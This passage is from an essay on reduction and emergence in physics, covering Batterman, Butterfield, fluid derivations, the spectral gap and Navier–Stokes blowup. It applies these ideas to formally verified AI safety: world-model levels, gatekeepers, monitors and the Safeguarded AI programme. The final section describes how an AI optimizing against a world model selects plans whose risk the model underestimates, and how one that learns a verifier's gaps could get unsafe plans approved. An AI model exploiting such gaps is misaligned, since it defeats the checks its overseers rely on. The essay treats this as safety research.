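One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, in which a nitrogen atom sits to one side of three hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen tunnels to the other side and back about 24 billion times a second. The molecule's lowest-energy state is an equal mixture of the two positions, as the symmetry of the laws requires. A sugar molecule also has a mirror image with nearly the same energy, but the molecule is so large that it never turns into its mirror image. A physicist who solved for the lowest-energy state of the sugar's atoms would get an equal mixture of left-handed and right-handed sugar, which is not found in plants. To describe real sugar, the physicist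 needs the idea of a broken symmetry and the fact that living things make only one of the two forms.

### Batterman and the middle scales

Robert Batterman, a philosopher of physics, took the title of his 2013 essay "The Tyranny of Scales" from a phrase in a 2006 report on engineering simulation. He argues that the debate wrongly offers a choice between two extremes, deriving everything from atoms or treating the coarse law as a brute fact. Modelers of real materials instead study structures of intermediate size, such as grains, voids and small cracks, and use limiting arguments like homogenization to get from those structures to a coarse law.

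Aircraft aluminium shows why the middle scales matter. The alloy 7075 yields at about 100 megapascals when soft and about 500 after heat treatment. The atoms and the laws governing them are the same in both cases. The treated alloy is stronger mainly because finely scattered particles, a few nanometres wide, form during the treatment and block the movement of defects.

This rules out a derivation from the laws alone, but not one from the laws plus the positions of all the atoms, since those positions include the particles. Batterman's other argument is harder to answer. A calculation that follows every atom in one bar of metal shows how that bar behaves, but not why bars with quite different atoms obey the same law. The renormalization group and homogenization explain this by showing which details stop mattering as the scale grows.

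### Butterfield's reply

Anderson and Batterman describe what is usually called *emergence*. Jeremy Butterfield, another philosopher of physics, argues that emergence is compatible with reduction, although many writers treat the two as opposites. In *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (2011), he defines emergence as behaviour that is novel compared with that of the parts and robust against changes in them. He defines reduction much as Nagel does, as a deduction that uses suitable definitions. In the companion paper, *Less is Different* (2011), he argues that many examples show emergence and reduction together, often because the deduction takes a limit such as an infinite number of atoms.

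A natural objection is that no real object has infinitely many atoms. Butterfield replies that a weaker form of the new behaviour already appears before the limit. As a simplified example, suppose $N$ atoms, each as magnetic as a single electron, always point the same way as one another. In equilibrium, their average alignment with a magnetic field $B$ is

$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{N\mu B}{k_BT}\right),$$

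where $\mu$ is the magnetic moment of one atom. With infinitely many atoms, the alignment jumps from −1 to +1 as the field changes sign. For any finite number it changes smoothly, but the change gets steeper as $N$ grows. At room temperature, 100 atoms need a field of about 12 tesla to reach 99 percent alignment, whereas 10<sup>20</sup> atoms need about 10<sup>-17</sup> tesla. No instrument could tell that from a jump.

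Batterman and Butterfield therefore disagree more about what counts as a derivation than about the physics. If a derivation may take limits and use facts about how the atoms are arranged, most of Batterman's cases count as derivations.

### Dependence, derivation and computation

Much of the remaining dispute comes from conflating three claims. Let $x$ be the fine state of a system and $c(x)$ its coarse values, such as average densities.

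*Dependence* means that $x$ determines $c(x)$, so two systems can't differ in their coarse values unless they differ in some fine detail. Philosophers call this *supervenience*.

*Derivability in principle* means that a coarse law follows from the fine laws under stated conditions. If the fine laws turn $x$ into $\phi_t(x)$ after time $t$, and the coarse law turns $c$ into $\Phi_t(c)$, someone could prove that

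$$c(\phi_t(x)) \approx \Phi_t(c(x))$$

for all, or nearly all, of the fine states that satisfy those conditions.

*Computability in practice* means that people can work out the coarse behaviour from the fine laws with the computers they have.

Dependence is much weaker than derivability. In the earlier example of a drifting substance, the coarse averages depend entirely on the fine contents, yet no exact law relates future averages to present averages alone. In his remark about chemistry, Dirac asserts that the higher-level laws can be derived from the lower-level ones but denies that they can be computed. Anderson clearly accepts that the higher level depends on the lower and denies that it can be computed, but he is less clear about whether its laws can be derived.

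### From colliding spheres to a fluid

In 1900 David Hilbert asked mathematicians to derive the laws of fluids from the motion of atoms, using Ludwig Boltzmann's theory of gases as an intermediate step. Deng, Hani and Ma completed this derivation for a simple kind of gas in *Hilbert's sixth problem* (2025).

Their atoms are $N$ hard spheres of diameter $\varepsilon$ that bounce off one another in a box of width 1. The box is periodic, so a sphere that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite one. Boltzmann's equation describes the density $n$ of spheres with position $x$ and velocity $v$:

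$$\frac{\partial n}{\partial t} + v\cdot\nabla_x n = \alpha\,Q(n,n), \qquad \alpha = N\varepsilon^2.$$

$Q$ represents the effect of collisions and $\alpha$ is the collision rate (this is the three-dimensional version). To write $Q$ in terms of $n$ alone, Boltzmann assumed that spheres about to collide are statistically independent.

The derivation takes two limits. In the first, the spheres become more numerous and smaller while $\alpha$ stays fixed, and Boltzmann's equation becomes exact. In the second, $\alpha$ grows without limit, and Boltzmann's equation turns into a fluid equation. Mathematicians already understood the second limit fairly well. For the first, Oscar Lanford had proved in 1975 that Boltzmann's equation holds for a very short time, but deriving a fluid equation requires it to hold through a huge number of collisions. *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from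 hard sphere dynamics* (2024), by the same three mathematicians, extended the proof to any period over which Boltzmann's equation has a suitable solution. That proof applied to unbounded space, where a fixed group of spheres eventually flies apart. In a periodic box, the spheres can keep colliding forever, so the 2025 paper needed new estimates to show that this is unlikely.

The result fits Nagel's account well. Its bridge law defines the fluid's velocity at a point as the suitably scaled average velocity of the nearby spheres. The limits are essential, as Batterman would expect, but the whole argument is still a deduction, which is consistent with Butterfield's view.

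The conditions are strict:

- The gas has to be dilute. The spheres fill a share of the box proportional to $N\varepsilon^3 = \alpha\varepsilon$, which shrinks to zero in the first limit. Molecules fill less than a thousandth of the volume of ordinary air, but in water they practically touch.
- The spheres start at random and almost independently. The theorem gives the right fluid behaviour with a probability that approaches 1, not for every starting arrangement. It can't cover every arrangement, because reversing all the velocities in a gas that has settled down would make it return to its earlier state.
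- For the Navier-Stokes equations, the gas starts close to uniform equilibrium, so it flows slowly compared with its molecules.
- The fluid equation has to have a smooth solution for the whole period.

There is also a condition on how fast the two limits are taken together. With $\delta = 1/\alpha$ and a flow that lasts for a time $T$ of at least $\delta$, it is

$$\frac{T}{\delta^2} \ll \sqrt{\ln|\ln\varepsilon|}.$$

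For air in a box one metre wide, $\alpha$ is about 3 million and $\varepsilon$ is about 4 × 10<sup>-10</sup>. With $T = 1$, the left side of the inequality is about 10<sup>13</sup> and the right side is 1.8. Even if $\alpha$ were 10 and "much less than" meant only "less than", the diameter $\varepsilon$ would have to be so small that the number of zeros after its decimal point would itself have more than 4,300 digits. The theorem therefore proves that the fluid equations are the correct limit but gives no error bound for any real gas. The equations hold much more widely than the conditions this proof needs. For example, the theorem doesn't apply to water at all, but the Navier-Stokes equations describe water extremely well.

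### A property that no procedure can decide

Derivation can fail in a more basic way in quantum materials. The *spectral gap* of a material is the energy needed to raise a sample of unlimited size from its lowest-energy state to the next one. The gap largely determines how the material behaves near absolute zero, and phase transitions occur where the gap falls to zero.

Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015) that no general procedure can take the forces between a material's neighbouring particles and decide whether the material has a spectral gap. They designed imaginary materials whose lowest-energy state encodes the run of a computer program, so that the presence of a gap depends on whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program. A general procedure for the gap would do exactly that,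 so it can't exist.

Simulating larger and larger samples doesn't help. Until the sample is large enough to hold the whole run, a program that stops after 10<sup>100</sup> steps looks exactly like one that never stops. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extended the result to chains of particles.

*The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) found a one-sided exception. An algorithm can calculate upper limits on the gap that get ever closer to the true value, though nobody can compute in general how close they are at any stage. No general algorithm can do the same with lower limits, even for chains, and guaranteeing that a material has a gap would require a lower limit above zero.

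The forces between the particles still determine the gap, but it can't always be derived from them. Cubitt and colleagues also showed that, for any consistent set of axioms a computer could list, there are materials for which those axioms can neither prove nor disprove that a gap exists.

The result matters less for ordinary physics than it might seem, because it concerns infinite samples of materials designed for the proof. For a finite sample, the gap is the difference between the two lowest eigenvalues of a finite matrix, which a computer could find in principle. The matrix for 100 two-state particles has about 10<sup>30</sup> rows, so the calculation becomes impractical long before Turing's problem matters. Physicists have also proved or measured the gap in many particular materials, but no single method can work for all materials, however powerful computers become.

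### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier-Stokes equations treat a fluid as a continuous substance, and the version mathematicians usually study also assumes constant density. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof, found by about 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours, that these equations can predict infinite speeds. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit within a finite time, although its total kinetic energy stays bounded.

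OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a vortex in which fluid spirals inwards, spins faster and leaves along the axis. If $\tau$ is the time left before the blowup, the vortex core satisfies

$$\text{radius} \sim \tau^{1/2}, \qquad \text{speed} \sim \tau^{-1/2-h}, \qquad \text{energy} \sim \tau^{1/2-3h},$$

where $h$ is a constant between 0 and 0.01. The speed becomes infinite, but the core shrinks so fast that its energy falls to zero.

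Keeping the force smooth is harder than writing down a flow with infinite speeds and calculating the force it would need. The vortex alone would need an infinite force around the edge of its core, so the proof adds rapid ripples there. These ripples carry momentum in a way that cancels the infinite part of the force.

A real fluid would stop obeying these equations before the blowup. If we ignore $h$ and set the unknown constants to 1, the core has a radius of roughly $\sqrt{\nu\tau}$ and a speed of roughly $\sqrt{\nu/\tau}$, where $\nu$ is the viscosity. In water, the core would reach the speed of sound, about 1,480 metres per second, when its radius is about 0.7 nanometres, little more than the width of two water molecules. The equations assume a continuous fluid of constant density, and neither assumption holds at that size and speed. But the equations contain neither the speed of sound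 nor the size of a molecule, so a program that solves them would pass this point without warning.

A computer checked the proof in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. That is a reason to treat the written argument with care, but it doesn't invalidate the theorem proved in Lean.

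Engineers are mostly unconcerned. Kovac's *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* calls the flow so contrived that it is unlikely to matter for any physical system. It quotes Florian Schaefer of New York University, who says the equations have a "regime of validity" in which they describe the physics well enough.

Later work makes the example look less isolated. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, start from any smooth flow, bring a small region of it to rest, and insert a shrunken copy of OpenAI's vortex there. For a fluid that starts at rest, they show that forces causing a blowup lie arbitrarily close to every smooth force, provided the measure of closeness gives little weight to very fine detail. Such a force would still need an exact pattern on scales smaller than a molecule.

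In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved, with heavy use of AI, that a smoothly moving fluid can blow up without any outside force, so the infinite speeds don't depend on an artificial one. According to *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), they first computed an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies nearby. This proof also has a Lean version.

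### Trusting a law that nobody has derived

Nagel treats a law that has not been derived as a separate hypothesis that rests on its own tests. Hooke's law and the Navier-Stokes equations for water have passed so many tests that deriving them would add little confidence within the tested range. A derivation would add the most confidence outside that range, because its conditions indicate where the law may fail. Deng and colleagues' proof, for example, requires a smooth fluid solution, so it stops applying before any blowup.

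If Anderson is right, the lack of a derivation is normal and is not evidence against a law. But a law discovered by experiment at its own level also has to be checked at that level. An engineer who knew everything about a material's atoms would still have to measure its strength by pulling on a test bar.

On Batterman's view, trust in a higher-level law depends on the structures between the atomic scale and the bulk material. A strength measured on heat-treated 7075 aluminum doesn't predict the strength of the same alloy after a fire has softened it, even though its chemical composition is unchanged. An engineer should therefore ask which middle-scale structures the tests held fixed, and whether they will stay fixed in service. Where a limiting argument shows that a detail doesn't matter, the engineer can ignore it without having derived the law from any particular atoms.

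Butterfield's position gives more hope that a derivation exists, but a law derived in a limit is only approximate for a real object. The error may be too small to measure, as for the 10<sup>20</sup> magnetic atoms, or its size may be unknown, as for air in a box. The spectral gap result also means that some properties may have no derivation, so waiting for better computers isn't always sensible.

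None of the four positions turns a record of successful tests into an error bound. Someone who needs a guarantee can still use an underived law by stating the range where it applies as an assumption and checking that conditions stay within that range. For example, engineers usually treat air as having constant density only when it moves slower than about 0.3 times the speed of sound. A program can reject any result in which a computed speed exceeds that limit, which would catch the vortex long before its speed became infinite.

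## Which levels of description a safety-verifying world model needs

An AI autopilot would rely on dozens of laws like these, for air, metal, motors and computer chips. Anyone who wants to prove the autopilot safe has to decide which of these laws to include in the world model, and in how much detail. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked, not by the size of the things it describes. The autopilot examples in the table are invented.

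| Level | World model | Example for an autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, only assumptions implicit in the training data | a network trained on recorded flights |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | a second network that predicts the aircraft's next state |
| 2 | machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | AI-written programs that describe the aircraft, compared with textbook aerodynamics |
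| 3 | causal models that human experts have fully audited | the same programs after engineers have checked every part |
| 4 | models proved to be sound abstractions of physical law | a wing model proved to permit everything the wing's atoms can do |
| 5 | none, because the specification must hold in every possible world | a proof that the autopilot never commands a flap angle above 30 degrees |

Level 5 needs no assumptions about the world, but it covers very little. The proof about the flap command still holds if the flap jams, or if 30 degrees is far too much at the aircraft's speed. Proving anything about stress in the wing requires a model of the wing. One system can mix levels. Dalrymple and colleagues, for example, suggest modelling sensors very rigorously and social phenomena less so.

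Levels 2 and 3 use *causal* models, which predict what happens when someone intervenes. Suppose a power grid's records show that batteries discharge whenever the grid's frequency is low. Operators discharge them to raise the frequency, but a model trained only to predict could treat discharging as a sign of low frequency, and a controller relying on that model might switch the batteries off. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that good prediction therefore isn't enough for safety.

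Models learned from data can also be confidently wrong in new situations. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a Bayesian remedy, which is to keep many theories that fit the data and weight each by its probability. If two theories of wing icing are equally probable and only one predicts that a manoeuvre is safe, the verifier can give the manoeuvre only a 50 percent chance of being safe. The remedy doesn't help if the true theory is missing from the collection.

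Level 4, a stack of increasingly coarse physical models with a proof linking each model to the next, is the most ambitious. Dalrymple and colleagues expect it to take an immense amount of computation. The proofs are also missing. The best derivation of the fluid equations from colliding spheres gives no error bound for real air, and most closures used in engineering have no error bound.

### Chaos and the chance that the model is wrong

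A common objection is that the world is too complex and chaotic to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer first that a world model should include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. Their lower bound on the confidence after $n$ steps is $(1-\epsilon)^n$, where $\epsilon$ is the chance of a model error per step. With a 1 in 10,000 chance and 10,000 steps, this is

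$$(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

A controller that acts once a second reaches 10,000 steps in less than three hours. Keeping the confidence at 99 percent for a year would require an $\epsilon$ of about 3 × 10<sup>-10</sup>. Testing alone couldn't establish an $\epsilon$ that small, because it would take about 300 years of error-free operation.

For the formula to hold, $\epsilon$ must also be an upper bound on the chance of an error at each step given that none has occurred so far. If $\epsilon$ bounds only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guaranteed confidence is $1 - n\epsilon$, which is zero in this example.

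Their second answer is that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably must have an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a planner needs only one working plan and can correct mistakes along the way, whereas a verifier has to rule out every bad outcome, including side effects the planner didn't model. The planner's model may also be encoded in a neural network that nobody can audit.

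Dalrymple and colleagues rightly add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but explicit assumptions can still be wrong.

Chaos itself is often a smaller problem than the objection suggests, because a safety specification rarely requires a forecast of the system's detailed state. Conserved quantities or feedback control can also keep a chaotic system within known limits.

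### People as sets of possible behaviour

Human behaviour is harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable, and point out that such a model would itself be a form of general AI. They suggest listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe in every case.

A self-driving car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour) that can brake at 5 metres per second squared stops in 2 seconds, ignoring reaction time. A pedestrian who can run at 3 metres per second covers 6 metres in that time, so the car is certain to avoid a collision only if nobody is within about 6 metres of the road ahead of it. This calculation requires only a top speed for the pedestrian, not a model of their brain.

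But on most city streets there are people on the pavement closer than that. At 3 metres per second the distance shrinks to 1.8 metres, but the car is then barely faster than a jogger. To drive at a useful speed, it has to assume that people on the pavement mostly stay there, and the guarantee depends on this assumption. For a chatbot the method fails almost completely, because a user might commit a serious crime after reading an answer.

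### The dispute over complete physical models

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make much stronger claims in *Provably safe systems*. They write that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems, and that dangerous machines should act only with a proof of safety. For example, drones wouldn't fly without one, and biochemical design software would produce only designs provably safe for humans.

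They support this with Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which they take to imply that if a safety property can't be proved, there must be a way to violate it. The theorem guarantees only that a violation is consistent with the axioms. The violation is a real flaw if the axioms exactly describe a computer with finitely many states, but if they are a coarse model of a drone in the wind, it may require a gust that never occurs.

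*The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (Carroll, 2021) provides the physics behind the optimistic view. An *effective field theory* describes physics within a range of energies and interaction strengths that the theory itself specifies. Once experiments have confirmed the theory within that range, physicists can be confident that it will stay accurate there. Carroll applies this to the "Core Theory", which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's general relativity, and argues that it covers everyday life. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Carroll to support ignoring quantum gravity when verifying today's AI systems. Their specification would also forbid the AI from moving the system outside the range where the physics is known.

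However, Carroll explicitly doesn't claim that anyone understands the higher levels. The argument shows that chemistry and biology depend on known physics, but a verifier also needs to derive chemical and biological behaviour, with error bounds, on an existing computer.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of rules. This conflicts with Carroll's argument about fundamental laws in everyday conditions, but it is largely right that biology has nothing like a complete set of rules that a verifier could use. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells, all more complicated. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds adds that biologists don't know what much of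 the RNA in the human body does.

Dickson also argues that nobody can measure the initial conditions. In 2024 Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce 1.4 million petabytes.

Even successful verification often covers only a small part of the risk. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. But according to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

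### Answers to Dickson

A commenter on Dickson's post replies that the actual proposals are narrower. A DNA synthesizer that provably refuses certain known pathogens needs a reliable check against a list, not a simulation of the human body. This is a fair answer for that machine, but Dickson's objection applies fully to another system that Dalrymple and colleagues describe. That system would use a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound.

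A safety guarantee does not require complete initial conditions. In the original thesis of the UK's Safeguarded AI programme, Dalrymple asks for guarantees that hold across a range of plausible starting conditions. To prove that a heated room stays below 25 degrees, an engineer needs a range for its starting temperature, not the position of every air molecule. This method works when the range stays narrow over time. It may not stay narrow in a human body, where small molecular differences can determine whether a patient recovers or dies.

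Engineers can also choose what they verify. Unlike the human body, a lock, a chip or a motor controller can be designed with simple parts and wide margins so that a proof is possible.

Dickson expected AI to help more with proofs than with models, and so far that looks right. AI agents have since proved very hard theorems about the Navier-Stokes equations, and a short, trusted program can check such proofs. But the program checks only that the conclusion follows from the model, not that the model matches the world.

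In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that some of the limits are fundamental, partly because even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly. This doesn't prevent engineers from designing particular systems that are easy to check.

### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed

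The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, now a £59 million programme. In his original thesis, Dalrymple planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep another AI within agreed limits by checking proofs about its effects. The proofs would rest on world models that teams of people had audited. Models from different fields would be linked, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model, for example, would change electricity demand in a power-grid model. The aim was to demonstrate the approach in at least one field, such as grid balancing.

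In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so the programme no longer needed to pay a team to develop specialized ones. It moved £18 million from that work to mathematical tools. ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where it is spending £22 million on eight projects. Their targets include software for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

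Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out a new plan in May 2026 that starts with cybersecurity and moves on to physical systems as the tools improve. Ammann attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the fading prospect of an international agreement on gatekeepers, not to a failure of physical modelling. Software is also a much easier place to start, because people wrote the rules at every level, from the program down to the processor's instructions, so a proof can connect the levels exactly. Ammann cites an earlier US programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

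For scientific models, such as those of climate, epidemics and ecosystems, Ammann suggests that the target of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". This seems to mean that software would check whether linked models contradict one another or the evidence, rather than prove that they match the world. If an epidemic model predicts that half the workforce will stay at home while a power grid model assumes normal office demand, a program can flag the conflict. Such checks would be useful, but models can be consistent and still share a mistake, as climate models do with low clouds.

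### A procedure for choosing levels

In a comment on self-driving cars, Omohundro calls for formal models of "the relevant dynamics of each level". The difficulty is deciding what is relevant. Dalrymple and colleagues say the right amount of detail depends on the specification and on how people will use the system, which suggests the following procedure:

1. List the quantities in the specification, their limits and how long the guarantee has to last.
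2. Add each lower-level process whose variation could push one of those quantities past its limit, and repeat for the processes just added.
3. Represent everything else by a set of possible behaviours wide enough to include what really happens.
4. Monitor the assumptions while the system runs, and have a safe backup ready.

Steps 2 and 3 share a budget. Let $m$ be the margin between the model's prediction and the limit. If an omitted process $i$ can vary by at most $\Delta_i$, and each unit of variation changes the quantity by at most $L_i$, the omissions are safe when

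$$\sum_i L_i\,\Delta_i \le m.$$

A process that uses up too much of the margin needs a more detailed model. A large margin therefore allows a coarser world model.

For step 4, Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, and a certificate that covers all three together. In the earlier example, suppose the monitor catches 99 percent of model errors in time and the backup always works. The chance per step of an uncaught error then falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, and the confidence after 10,000 steps rises from 37 to 99 percent.

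### A power-grid controller

Suppose an AI system has to keep a grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz, above 49.5 (the other numbers here are invented). When a power station fails, the remaining generators cover the shortfall by giving up some of the energy of their rotation, so they slow down. If they store energy $E$ and the shortfall is $P$, the frequency $f$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{fP}{2E}.$$

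If the grid has 150 gigajoules stored and loses a 1.8-gigawatt station, the frequency falls by 0.3 hertz per second and reaches the limit in 1.7 seconds. The model must therefore include how the generators rotate, how power flows and how fast reserves respond. It can leave out the metal grains in the turbines, because they matter here only in that they could cause a turbine to break, and the model already includes the sudden loss of a station.

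If solar panels replace half of the spinning generators, the stored energy falls to 75 gigajoules and the limit is only 0.8 seconds away. A 0.2-second delay in a backup battery's electronics then takes up 24 percent of the available time, up from 12 percent, so the electronics may need their own detailed model.

The model can allow for any increase in demand up to 0.2 gigawatts during those seconds, so it doesn't have to predict what millions of customers will do. This allowance raises the worst shortfall to 2 gigawatts.

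A monitor can track the stored energy and the output of the largest station. If the stored energy gets too low, the backup can start more generators or reduce that station's output. The weakest assumption is that only one large station fails at a time. A storm or a cyberattack could disconnect several at once, and the monitor might detect this only after the frequency starts to fall.

### Verified software on imperfect hardware

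Suppose the specification allows only people with valid credentials to read a file. A proof about the program normally assumes that a stored bit changes only when the program changes it. But a bit in a real chip is a physical state that heat, radiation or deliberate interference can alter. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

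The world model therefore has to include the processor, the memory, and any physical signal that could reveal the file's contents, such as the chip's power use. It doesn't need to include every atom if the designers can limit how often bits flip by accident. Error-correcting memory, for example, can repair one wrong bit in each stored word, so the proof can assume at most one wrong bit per word. A monitor can count the repairs and shut the machine down if they become too frequent.

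Random faults rarely hit the same word twice, but an attacker who can cause one fault may be able to cause two, so the usual probabilities don't apply. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys, ideally with a proof that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack. Such a proof would require knowing every way to disturb the chip, which is the Level 4 problem again. Dickson adds that a buyer would have to confirm that the machine in front of them matches the one in the proof.

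### A medical treatment

For a drug given by continuous infusion, the steady concentration in the blood is the infusion rate divided by the *clearance*, the volume of blood the body clears of the drug each hour. In an invented example, clearance varies between patients from 2 to 10 litres per hour, and concentrations above 8 milligrams per litre are toxic. Limiting the infusion to 16 milligrams per hour keeps every patient's steady concentration at or below 8 milligrams per litre. Calculating this limit requires only the lowest clearance and the toxic threshold, so a model of the whole patient isn't necessary.

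At that rate, though, patients with the fastest clearance reach only 1.6 milligrams per litre, which may be too little to help them. A pump that measures the concentration and adjusts the dose could treat them properly, and an engineer could still prove that it never exceeds the limit, as long as the sensor works.

The specification "the drug will not seriously harm this patient" requires far more detail. A rare immune reaction can occur even at a safe concentration, and may depend on the patient's genes or past infections, so Step 2 keeps adding levels, through organs and cells down to single molecules. Stopping earlier and using a set of possible behaviours doesn't help, because that set includes fatal immune reactions. Doctors therefore have to rely on clinical trials and on monitoring the patient. A verifier can still enforce a narrower rule, such as keeping doses within the range that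 the trials tested.

### Why an optimizer finds the model's errors

A world model's errors matter more when an AI system uses it to search for the best plan than in ordinary use. Suppose many plans are equally risky, the model estimates each plan's risk with a random error, and the AI picks the plan with the lowest estimate. It will pick a plan whose risk the model badly underestimates, even if the model is right on average and the AI has no intention of deceiving anyone. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average underestimate for the chosen plan is 3.2 standard deviations with 1,000 plans and 4.9 with a million.

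In the learned copper model, for example, cracks often healed. An AI using that model to design a long-lasting part would favour loads under which the simulated cracks disappear. If the healing is an error, the AI would be selecting for that error.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar problem with safety specifications, which they call Goodhart's law. A measure that usually tracks harm can stop tracking it once a system optimizes against it. They also expect powerful AI to create new situations. Both points are reasons not to estimate $\epsilon$ from ordinary operation. If a model wrongly approves 1 in 10,000 unsafe plans and an AI proposes a million unsafe plans, about 100 will pass. An AI that learns what the model misses could get far more of them approved.

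A bound that holds in every case solves this problem within its range. If the true stress never exceeds the predicted stress plus $b$, no search will find an exception. Sound abstractions are therefore more useful when an AI chooses the plans than when a human engineer chooses among a few familiar designs.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing the safety measure further. But an AI that is also trying to cut costs or save time will keep searching for cheaper or faster plans that still pass. Where the world model contains a learned component without a proven bound, the safest option is to allow only plans close to conditions that people have already tested, which rules out many of the new ideas that make the AI useful.
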